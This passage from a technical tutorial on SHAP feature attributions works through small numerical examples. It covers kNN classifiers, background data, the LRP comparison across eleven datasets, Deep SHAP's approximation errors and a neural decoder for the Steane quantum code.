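For most classifiers, the developers would explain the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, instead of the probability $p$. Attributions are added together, so they fit more naturally on a scale without limits than on one that runs from 0 to 1. Any total on the log-odds scale corresponds to a valid probability.

This doesn't work for kNN. If all five neighbours earn more than $50,000, then $p = 1$ and the log-odds are infinite, and if none do, then $p = 0$ and the log-odds are minus infinity. Finite attributions can't add up to either value.

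Using more background points doesn't solve this. The software averages the probabilities over the background points before converting them to log-odds, so the outputs for partial coalitions will often be finite. But the output for the full coalition is based on the prediction alone, which is still 0 or 1 whenever the neighbours agree, so its log-odds are infinite. An analyst could make them finite by adding one imaginary vote to each side, which would turn five votes out of five into six out of seven, with log-odds of 1.79. But adding two votes to each side would give 1.25, so the SHAP values would depend on an arbitrary choice. The demonstration applies SHAP to the probability directly, so an attribution of 0.2 corresponds to one neighbour's vote.

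### One median person or a sample of people

When the median is the only background point, SHAP explains why a person's prediction differs from the prediction for one imaginary person, who has the median value of each feature. This imaginary person may not resemble anyone in the data, because each median is calculated separately.

Any value that more than half of the people share is the median. Most people in the census data are white, most are men, and most come from the United States, so for a white American man, the SHAP values of race, sex and country are exactly zero. His prediction might still change if the model received a different race or sex, but the calculation doesn't include such a change. An analyst checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude from those zeros that it ignores race and sex.

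A sample of people as background data avoids this. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a background sample are the average of the SHAP values for its members taken one at a time. The six-point example, in its original units, illustrates the rule:

| Background data | Output with no features known | SHAP values of features 1, 2, 3 |
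|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/6 |
| both points | 1/6 | 19/36, 1/9, 7/36 |

The point (0, 1, 0) has the same value on feature 2 as the query, so feature 2 has a SHAP value of 0 when that point is the only background. With both points in the background, its SHAP value is 1/9, half of the 2/9 it had with the first point alone.

The choice of background can even reverse a ranking. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a model that adds up four features, for a case with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. With zeros as the background, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 random points between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The feature with the largest attribution now has the smallest in size, and every attribution is negative because all four feature values are below the background average of about 5. The paper describes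 the second set of SHAP values as less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works. But they reasonably explain why this case scores 10 when the average is about 20, which is a different question.

A single reference point makes sense when there is a natural one, such as a healthy patient or an applicant who just qualifies for a loan. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites similar advice from Google to use a single reference point only if it is informative for comparison. The median census respondent is a weak choice because there is little reason to ask why a person's income differs from that of an imaginary composite.

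A different background sample gives different SHAP values. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that both the values and the feature rankings became more stable as the sample grew, although it tested only one deep learning model on one dataset. It recommends using as large a background as is practical, up to the whole training set. Computing time rises in proportion to the background's size. The demonstration took 43 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions of the standardised model with the median as the only background point, so 100 points would take more than an hour on the same machine. The median is fixed for a given training set, but this doesn't make it a good comparison.

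### From single predictions to an overall ranking

The demonstration ranks features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values over the 1,000 predictions, which gives the same order as the mean absolute SHAP value. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls ranking by this mean a heuristic and distinguishes it from scores that measure how much a feature improves the model's performance. In the raw census model, for example, the survey weight can change many predictions without making them more accurate.

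In the standardised model, marital status matters most on average, but capital gain can matter more for a particular person. The mean tends to hide such effects, and using the median as the background makes this worse. Most people have no capital gain, so the median is zero and each of them gets an attribution of exactly zero for this feature. The few large attributions are then averaged with hundreds of zeros.

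SHAP's *beeswarm plot* partly solves this problem by showing one dot per person for each feature, so a few large attributions stand out as a tail. The plot can also sort features by their largest absolute SHAP value instead of the mean. This makes rare effects easier to find, but a single unusual person can put a feature at the top.

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of an effect, and readers may assume that an important feature pushes predictions one way. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that it need not. Their example has two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the first of them symmetric around 0, and the model

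$$f(x_1,x_2) = a\,(x_1^2 - 1) + c\,x_2 .$$

The SHAP values are the two terms of the sum. If both features follow a normal distribution, with $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 1.94 for the first feature and 0.80 for the second. But a straight-line fit to the model gives the first feature a coefficient of exactly 0, because high and low values raise the output equally.

Kim and colleagues propose reporting the coefficients of such a fit next to the mean absolute SHAP values, along with a measure of how well the fit reproduces the model. In this example the fit would capture only 1/9 of the variance in the output, so its zero coefficient is not good evidence that the feature has no effect. A scatter plot of the feature's SHAP values against its own values would show the U-shape directly.

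### When a small average justifies dropping a feature

A model can depend on a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is tiny, or even exactly zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring.

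Filling in absent features from the background creates many combinations that fall off the ring, where there are no data. The model's outputs there can cancel the effect on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such outputs with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required the first feature's SHAP values to be zero on the ring and maximised the difference between the outputs at two points with the same value of the second feature.

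Three data points are enough to check the effect by hand. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1 - 6x_2)$, and let the data, which also serve as the background, be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally common. The model outputs −1, 1 and 0 on these points, so its output equals feature 1 on the data.

For the point (1, 0), the four coalition values are:

- With no features known, the output is the average over the data, which is 0.
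- With feature 1 known, feature 2 is 0 in two of the background points and 1 in the third, so the output is $(1 + 1 - 5)/3 = -1$.
- With feature 2 known, the output is the average of −1, 1 and 0, which is 0.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Feature 1 lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The entire attribution goes to feature 2, although feature 2 has the same value at (−1, 0), where the output is −1. The SHAP value of feature 1 is also 0 at the other two data points. An analyst who dropped feature 1 because of these zeros would lose the only feature that distinguishes an output of 1 from an output of −1.

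The −5 comes from the point (1, 1), which never occurs in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also look at SHAP values for such points. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the values that individual features take in the data, the model doesn't depend on that feature at any of these combinations, which include the real data points. In the three-point example, feature 1's SHAP value at (1, 1) is −3, so this test correctly doesn't rule out feature 1.

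In practice, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data table independently, run Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table, and average the absolute values. For the three-point model, the average of exact SHAP values over all the shuffled combinations is 2/3 instead of 0. A small average now comes with a guarantee. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ over the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use feature $i$ and satisfies

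$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $X$ follows the shuffled distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a version for Kernel SHAP too, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. It holds however far Kernel SHAP's results are from the exact SHAP values.

The guarantee is useful only for very small averages. With the 13 features of the original census model, $d^2$ is 169. For any model with outputs between 0 and 1, a function that always returns 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. The theorem improves on this only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0015, which is less than one neighbour's vote in every 130 predictions. The error is also an average over shuffled data. If the features are strongly related, real cases may be only a small part of that data, and the error on them could be larger.

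Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, since better methods exist. They wanted to know whether a common practice is sound. The scientific papers they surveyed mostly use the averages to choose features for closer study. One study of physiological ageing picked the top 20 of 48 variables, and one of wastewater treatment picked the top 4 of 32. Making a shortlist is less risky than deleting the other features from the model, but the counterexample still applies, because the shortlist could omit a feature that matters.

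## Eleven datasets: SHAP against scores made for nearest neighbours

Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling need only a model's outputs, so they don't use the distances behind a kNN classifier's vote. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues base their feature scores on these distances in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025). They rewrite a two-class kNN classifier as a small neural network that makes the same prediction as the classifier on every input, then trace the network's output back to the features. They compared these scores with SHAP values on eleven datasets.

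### The vote as a three-layer network

Let $k$ be odd, and let $q = (k+1)/2$ be the number of votes needed for a majority. As a sphere grows from the new case $x$, the predicted class is the first to have $q$ training points inside it. The prediction is therefore positive exactly when the $q$-th nearest positive point is closer to $x$ than the $q$-th nearest negative point.

The network makes this comparison in three layers. The first has one unit for every pair of a positive point $u_i$ and a negative point $u_j$, and each unit computes the difference between two squared distances:

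$$z_{ij} = \|x-u_j\|^2 - \|x-u_i\|^2 = w_{ij}\cdot(x - m_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = 2(u_i-u_j), \quad m_{ij} = \tfrac12(u_i+u_j).$$

The result is positive if $x$ is closer to the positive point. Both distances contain the term $\|x\|^2$, which cancels, so each unit is a linear model with one weight per feature. For each negative point, the second layer takes the $q$-th largest of these results over the positive points (a ranked maximum). The third layer takes the $q$-th smallest of the second layer's results (a ranked minimum). The output is

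$$g(x) = d_-^2 - d_+^2,$$

where $d_-$ and $d_+$ are the distances to the $q$-th nearest negative and positive points.

In the six-point example, $q = 2$. The second-nearest positive point to the query (1, 1, 1) is A, at a squared distance of 0.66, and the second-nearest negative point is F, at 1.82. The network outputs the difference, 1.16, so the class is positive. The network makes the same decisions as the classifier, but its output is a difference in squared distances, which changes continuously, rather than a share of votes, which changes in jumps.

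### From the output back to the features

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output backwards through its layers. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs, until everything has reached the features. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) had already rewritten a clustering method as a neural network and propagated its output back in this way.

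In a kNN classifier, a single pair of points determines $g(x)$. For the six-point query, this pair is A and F, whose unit has the weights (1.8, 1.6, −1.4). Multiplying each weight by the query's distance from the midpoint in that feature gives 0.99, 0.80 and −0.63, which add up to 1.16. Feature 3 counts against the positive class because F's value of 0.9 is much closer than A's 0.2 to the query's value of 1.

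Scores from one pair would depend heavily on which two points happen to be $q$-th in line. Bley and colleagues therefore spread the output evenly over a band of neighbours on either side of the $q$-th. With the width they recommend, the band covers the $k$ nearest positive points and the $k$ nearest negative points. The score of feature $f$ is then an average over all pairs in the band:

$$E_f = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\,(x_f - \eta\, m_{ij,f})\,w_{ij,f}.$$

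The setting $\eta$ fixes the reference point for the comparison. At $\eta = 1$, the reference point is the midpoint of each pair, where the unit's output is zero. At $\eta = 0$, it is the origin, which is the average case if the data are standardised. The kNN value is $\eta = 0.8$.

With three points in each class, the band in the six-point example includes all the training data, and the scores are 0.96, 0.39 and 0.12. Features 2 and 3 have equal SHAP values, but their scores differ by a factor of about three. The scores add up to 1.48 rather than the output of 1.16, so they lack SHAP's local accuracy.

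The average over pairs splits into one average over the positive points and another over the negative points, so the whole explanation takes about as much computation as evaluating the classifier twice.

### Removing features until the class flips

To compare the methods, Bley and colleagues used a form of pixel-flipping, a common test that removes a case's features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. After each removal, they recorded +1 if the classifier still predicted the original class and −1 if the prediction had flipped. The average of these values is the area under the flipping curve. A lower area is better, because the prediction flips sooner if the top-ranked features are the ones it depended on.

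The six-point query shows how this works, if removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing feature 1 first flips the class immediately, and it stays flipped, so the area is −1. In the order 2-1-3, the class flips at the second removal and the area is −1/3. In the order 3-2-1, it flips only at the last removal and the area is 1/3. SHAP and LRP both rank feature 1 first, so both score −1, and the test doesn't show which of them is right about features 2 and 3.

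The test replaced removed features with random values that were plausible given the remaining features. The datasets included car ratings, wine and two sets of medical images with 784 pixels per image, and the test used up to 300 cases from each dataset. SHAP values came from permutation sampling, and occlusion was another baseline. The last column gives the largest standard deviation reported for each dataset.

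| Dataset | $k$ | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP | Largest std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (images) | 7 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 | 0.040 |
| BreastMNIST (images) | 9 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 | 0.061 |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 0.804 | 0.618 | 0.458 | 0.039 |
| Diabetes Risk | 3 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 | 0.047 |
| Catalyst | 5 | 0.559 | 0.487 | 0.369 | 0.072 |
| Concrete | 9 | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.027 |
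| Wine Quality | 25 | 0.457 | 0.426 | 0.393 | 0.023 |
| Real Estate Valuation | 3 | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.040 |
| Raisin | 19 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.022 |
| Rice | 25 | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.014 |
| Car Evaluation | 5 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.022 |

LRP beat SHAP on nine of the eleven datasets, and SHAP beat LRP on Car Evaluation and Rice. On PneumoniaMNIST, SHAP's area of 0.850 means that the model still predicted the original class at about 92% of the removal steps, compared with about 59% under LRP's ranking.

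LRP's lead is more than twice the largest standard deviation on four datasets (the two image sets, Breast Cancer, and Diabetes Risk), but less than one standard deviation on Raisin and Real Estate Valuation. Bley and colleagues call LRP's advantage highly significant, which fits only some of the datasets.

### Why a discrete vote hampers SHAP

Replacing one pixel out of 784 usually leaves the seven nearest neighbours unchanged, so occlusion gives the pixel a score of exactly zero. Permutation sampling replaces many pixels together, but each contribution still comes from comparing two inputs that differ in a single pixel. If the vote changes 20 times along each of ten feature orders, at most 200 pixels have a non-zero contribution, and the other 584 or more tie at zero. The test has to remove these tied pixels in an arbitrary order.

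The same study's results for support vector machines (SVMs), which add up smooth similarity scores instead of counting votes, offer some support for this explanation. On PneumoniaMNIST, SHAP's area was 0.587 for the SVM and 0.850 for kNN. LRP's area fell from 0.354 for the SVM to 0.189 for kNN, so the kNN predictions weren't simply harder to flip. On BreastMNIST, both methods did worse on kNN than on the SVM, but the difference was larger for SHAP.

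If the jumps in the vote are the problem, an analyst could keep SHAP but use it to explain $g(x)$ instead of the vote. Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling can both do this. In the six-point example, $g$ rises from −0.84 at the background point (0, 0, 0) to 1.16 at the query, and the exact SHAP values for this rise of 2 are 1.53, 0.43 and 0.03. Features 2 and 3 are no longer tied, so the tie came from the vote, not from the Shapley formula.

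The published comparison applies SHAP to the original vote and LRP to the network, so we can't separate the benefit of LRP from the benefit of a smoother output. For the SVMs, Bley and colleagues separated the two with a simple score that multiplies each feature by its gradient. Switching from the original SVM to its network form improved this score on every dataset, and the LRP rules improved it further. Applying SHAP to the network form of kNN would show how much of the gap on the image datasets remains.

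### Ten orders and one kind of test

The SHAP values were also estimated from only ten random feature orders, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed around a thousand samples per feature for a fairly low error. With one background point, ten orders take about 7,800 model evaluations for a 784-pixel image, so using many more would have required a lot of computation. For Car Evaluation, which has six features, ten orders take up to 52 evaluations and exact values take 64. Exact values were feasible on several of the small datasets, including Breast Cancer, which has nine features. Computing them there would have shown whether LRP's lead on that dataset came from sampling error.

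Bley and colleagues, by contrast, tuned LRP's settings. They generated 130 artificial datasets and chose $\eta$ and the width of the band by the same area score they later used to compare the methods. Tuning on separate data is sound practice. It doesn't explain a gap as large as the one on PneumoniaMNIST, but it could matter where the gap is 0.03.

In the usual version of this test, as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes it, the curve follows the model's numerical output. Here it records only the predicted class, so removing a feature that changes the vote from 9–0 to 5–4 has no effect on the curve until another removal changes the majority. SHAP values of the vote do credit the feature for those four votes, so a ranking can describe the vote correctly and still score poorly on this test.

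The rule for filling in removed features can also favour one method. In the 2019 clustering study, the LRP-based method did worse than two slower methods, but those two used the same reference point as the test, and *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* warns that this overstates their performance. Filling in random plausible values avoids that particular overlap, and it also differs from occlusion's own rule, which sets a missing feature to its mean.

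Such choices can reverse how methods rank. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared LRP with two gradient-based methods on image networks. When they filled in removed regions from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first of the three if the most important regions were removed first, and last if the least important were. When they used an image generator to fill in the regions, it ranked last with the first order and first with the second. LRP ranked first in two of these four set-ups and second in the others. Blücher and colleagues recommend combining the two removal orders, which gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling in. The kNN comparison used only one order and one way of filling in.

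### The difference in distance to the two classes

Vascotto and colleagues propose a simpler score. It takes the $k_e$ nearest training points from the predicted class and the $k_e$ nearest from the other class. For each feature, it subtracts the average distance to the predicted class from the average distance to the other class:

$$e_f = \frac{1}{k_e}\sum_{j}|x_f - u_{j,f}| - \frac{1}{k_e}\sum_{i}|x_f - u_{i,f}|,$$

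where $i$ runs over the points of the predicted class and $j$ over the others. A feature scores highly if the new case resembles its own class on that feature and differs from the other class. The last step rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1.

This is close to LRP. If $\eta = 1$, the LRP score for a positive prediction has the same form, but with squared differences instead of absolute ones and $k_e = k$. One group reached its formula by propagating relevance through a network, and the other by asking which features separate the classes near the new case.

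For the six-point query with $k_e = 3$, the scores before rescaling are 0.80, 0.33 and 0.07. With $k_e = 1$, the score compares only C, the nearest positive point, with E, the nearest negative one, and feature 3 becomes the most important:

| Score for the six-point query | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, share of votes | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SHAP, network output $g$ | 1.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
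| LRP, $\eta = 0.8$ | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Distance difference, $k_e = 3$ | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Distance difference, $k_e = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The scales differ from row to row, so only the proportions within a row are comparable. The classifier and its three neighbours are the same in all five rows.

Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on $k_e$ and say that their score varies too much. They measured the variation by changing test cases slightly, without changing the predicted class, and correlating the feature rankings before and after. The average correlation for kNN ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 across five datasets. For neural networks, with an attribution method designed for them, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.98. One reason they suggest is that the nearest points of the other class may be far away and scattered.

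They left SHAP out of their main analysis because its rankings were even less stable, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.36. But those figures come from the neural networks, so they don't show that the distance difference is more stable than SHAP on a kNN model. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since a score that always ranked the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

### Which features guarantee the class, and what would change it

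In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study two alternatives to giving every feature a number, both of which refer directly to the predicted class. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, preferably close to the original, that gets a different class.

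For the six-point query, feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason if every feature must lie between 0 and 1, because no values of features 2 and 3 in that range can make the prediction negative. If features may take any value, only all three together are a sufficient reason. For instance, at (1, 1, −10) the three nearest points are E, B and D, and two of them are negative. Lowering feature 1 from 1 to 0.29 gives a counterfactual, because E replaces A among the three nearest points and the class flips.

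A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, but a minimal reason isn't always the smallest. Barceló and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features in which features 1 and 2 together guarantee the class, and so does feature 3 alone. Both sets are minimal, but feature 3 alone is smaller. To find a minimal set, a program can start with all the features and go through them one by one, dropping each if the rest still guarantee the class. To find the smallest set, it may have to search a huge number of combinations.

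How hard these problems are depends on the distance measure. In the table, "fast" means that, for a fixed $k$, an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the data. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Distance | Closest counterfactual | Minimal sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
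| Euclidean | fast | fast | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences | hard | fast for $k=1$, hard for $k \ge 3$ | hard |
| Number of differing yes-or-no features | hard | fast for $k=1$, hard for $k \ge 3$ | hard |

The Euclidean case is easier because "closer to $u_i$ than to $u_j$" is a linear inequality in $x$, which is also why the network's first layer is linear. Flat surfaces therefore bound the region of each class, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point across the boundary. Even so, the running time grows roughly as the number of training points raised to a power proportional to $k$, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this dependence on $k$ is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

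Hard problems can still be practical to solve at moderate sizes. For $k = 1$, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data with hundreds of features in under two minutes. In one case, a classifier trained on black-and-white images of handwritten digits labelled an image as a 4, and the closest counterfactual, which it labelled as a 9, differed in 13 of the 784 pixels.

Finding even an approximately optimal counterfactual is hard in the worst case. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, consider counterfactuals that trade off the size of the change against the distance from a requested output. They prove that for kNN models with yes-or-no features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, again unless P = NP. They add that quick heuristics often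 find useful counterfactuals anyway, but can't rule out that a much smaller change would have been enough.

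## Deep SHAP in neural networks, from a two-unit example to a quantum error decoder

Kernel SHAP can explain a neural network just as it explains a kNN model. Deep SHAP is much faster because, like LRP, it works backwards through the network's layers, with roughly one backward pass for each background point. But its estimates have an error that extra computation doesn't remove.

### Multipliers: average slopes in place of gradients

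Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed to explain how a network's output differs from its output on a reference input. The reference works like a single background point. For every unit $x$ in the network, $\Delta x$ is the difference between its value for the case under explanation and its value for the reference. If $C_{xt}$ is the part of a later unit's change $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT attributes to $x$, the multiplier is

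$$m_{xt} = \frac{C_{xt}}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole change from the reference and not just a tiny step. Two rules supply most of the multipliers:

- In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight.
- When a unit applies a function to a single number $z$ to get $y$, the multiplier is $\Delta y/\Delta z$, the average slope between the reference and the case. This is the Rescale rule.

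The multipliers then combine across layers by a chain rule, $m_{xt} = \sum_j m_{xy_j}\,m_{y_jt}$, where the $y_j$ are the units in between. A feature's attribution is its multiplier for the output times its change. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this is ordinary backpropagation of gradients, except that the average slope replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit. Software can therefore reuse its gradient code to compute the attributions.

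The average slope solves a problem from the first section, where the unit $\max(0, 1-x)$ had zero gradient at $x = 2$. As $x$ goes from its reference value of 0 to 2, the number inside the unit falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and the multiplier of $x$ is −1/2. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of −1, equal to the whole change in the output.

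Lundberg and Lee noticed that these rules give exact Shapley values for small components. If a unit has one input, that input gets the whole change in the unit's output. In a weighted sum, each input gets its weight times its change, as in Linear SHAP. They also give a fast exact method for the maximum function, which many image networks use. For the maximum of 5, 4 and 0, with zeros as the background, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The first input gets 3 because it adds 5 if it comes before the second and 1 if it comes after, and the average is 3.

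Deep SHAP computes such values for each component and chains them with multipliers. The result is an approximation because the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values in general, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*.

### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show the error. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), let

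$$f(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1) + \text{ReLU}(0.8b).$$

The case is (1, 1) and the only background point is (0, 0).

| Coalition | Model input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {b} | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Feature $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its exact Shapley value is 1.5. Feature $b$ adds 0.8 or 1.8, so its value is 1.3.

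In the first unit, the weighted sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2, so Deep SHAP uses an average slope of 2/3. Feature $a$ contributes 2 to the rise in the weighted sum and gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, while $b$ contributes 1 and gets 2/3. The second unit passes its input on unchanged, so $b$ gets another 0.8. The attributions are about 1.33 for $a$ and 1.47 for $b$. They add up to 2.8, as the exact values do, but they rank $b$ above $a$, which reverses the exact ranking.

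The whole error comes from the first unit, where one slope replaces the bend at zero. Without the bend, $a$ would add 2 and $b$ would add 1. The bend reduces this total by 1, because the unit outputs nothing until the weighted sum has risen from −1 to 0. In the exact calculation, whichever feature comes first takes the full reduction, so each feature loses 0.5 on average. The slope of 2/3 instead cuts both contributions by a third, so $a$ loses 0.67 and $b$ only 0.33.

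If the first unit had no −1, its weighted sum would not be negative for any coalition, and Deep SHAP would be exact. In a network of such units, errors arise only when a unit falls on different sides of its bend for different coalitions. Real networks contain many units like this. As with permutation sampling, an analyst can't detect the error by checking the total, because the slopes always preserve the total.

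### Better rules, and the same function in a different network

Shrikumar and colleagues already knew that Rescale could mislead, and gave the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. With inputs of 3 and 2 and a reference of zeros, Rescale assigns the whole output, 2, to the second input. The exact Shapley values are 1 and 1, because raising either input alone from zero leaves the minimum at zero.

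They proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits a unit's inputs into those that push it up and those that push it down, then computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. This gives the correct 1 and 1 for the minimum. It doesn't help in the two-unit network, where $a$ and $b$ both push the first unit up and so belong to the same group.

Splitting the contributions at their mean instead of at zero would separate $a$ from $b$ and give the exact values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* tests a variant named after the mean on a single unit with four features. Over 100 cases, the variant's values were much closer to the exact ones than Rescale's, and somewhat closer than those of the original RevealCancel.

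Ancona and colleagues note another weakness of DeepLIFT, which is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}\big(a - 1 - \text{ReLU}(b)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(a-1) - \text{ReLU}(b)\big)$$

have the same output for every input. For the case (4, 1) and the background (0, 0), Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule gives 2.67 and −0.67 for the first network and 3 and −1 for the second. The exact values are 2.5 and −0.5 for both. Kernel SHAP can't make this kind of error because it uses only the network's outputs.

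### Gradient-based estimators

Integrated gradients is another fast method. It moves all the features together along a straight line from the background point $b$ to the case $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt .$$

The SHAP library's gradient-based estimator averages this quantity over the background data. It samples points along the lines, so its results contain some random error.

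In the two-unit network, the first unit is active only for the last two-thirds of the line. Integrated gradients therefore gives feature $a$ a value of $2 \cdot 2/3 = 1.33$ and $b$ a value of $2/3 + 0.8 = 1.47$, the same as Deep SHAP. The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output, because each unit's average gradient along the line equals its average slope. With more layers, they can differ. Integrated gradients gives 2.67 and −0.67 for both of the equivalent networks above, since it depends only on the function a network computes.

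Even an exact calculation of the integral doesn't give SHAP values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* identifies the result as the Aumann–Shapley value, which comes from games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. The method in effect adds a small slice of every feature at each step, rather than switching on one feature at a time. Ancona and colleagues doubt how well this suits a model with a limited number of features, some of which matter a lot individually. Gradient-based estimators also need a useful gradient, so they don't work for kNN.

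### One average background point is not enough

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only reference. This works for linear models, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls it incorrect for nonlinear ones. Suppose the background data for the two-unit network are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The network's outputs for these points are 0 and 1, so the average output is 0.5 and the attributions should add up to 2.3. At the average input, (0.5, 0), the output is 0, so attributions relative to that point add up to 2.8.

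The correct procedure runs Deep SHAP once for each background point and averages the attributions. In this example:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, both background points | 0.75 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| Deep SHAP, averaged over both points | 0.67 | 1.63 | 2.3 |
| Deep SHAP, average input as reference | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.8 |

Averaging corrects the total, but half of the first point's error remains.

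*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* shows a similar problem in a network that classifies small colour photographs. Dark parts of a photograph got low attributions when the reference was an all-black image, because they barely differ from black. Some dark regions got sizeable attributions when the background was 1,000 random photographs instead.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

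Lundberg and Lee's well-known 2017 experiment was the first to use SHAP on an image network, though it didn't test Deep SHAP. Using a network that recognises handwritten digits, they tried to turn 8s into 3s by removing pixels. They used each method to choose the 20% of pixels whose removal should favour a 3 over an 8, then measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits over 20 random images.

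Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, of which only the newer was explicitly meant to approximate Shapley values. The methods that came closer to SHAP values changed the log-odds more, which they took as support for SHAP.

The values under the SHAP label came from Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples per image, so the result doesn't show how closely Deep SHAP matches exact values. The methods also weren't fully comparable, because both versions of DeepLIFT explained the network's last linear layer, before scores are turned into probabilities, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output. The test used 20 images and one pair of digits, so it is weak evidence about image networks in general.

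### A neural decoder for the Steane code

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (Bödeker, Kusters and Müller, 2025) compares Deep SHAP directly with exact values in a neural network used for quantum error correction. Quantum computers make frequent errors, so the Steane code spreads the information of one logical qubit over seven physical qubits. Repeated parity checks reveal traces of errors without disturbing the stored information. A decoder uses the results to decide whether the logical qubit has flipped and needs correcting. Bödeker, Kusters and Müller trained neural networks to do this and used Deep SHAP to examine what the networks had learned.

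Bödeker and colleagues were particularly interested in hook errors, in which a single fault during a parity check spreads to two of the seven qubits. This is more than the code can correct from the parity checks alone. An extra "flag" qubit signals such faults, but the decoder must combine the right flag bit with the right parity bit. If a network has learned to do this, the SHAP values of the two bits should tend to rise and fall together. The researchers calculated the correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of bits, and the three known hook-error pairs stood out.

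They also tracked these correlations during training. At first, the network never made a correction, and it failed on about 4% of simulated circuits with a single fault. By the 27th pass through the training data, it could correct any single fault. The correlation for the hook-error pairs separated from that of the other pairs as the failures began to fall. It levelled off above 0.25 at around the 30th pass.

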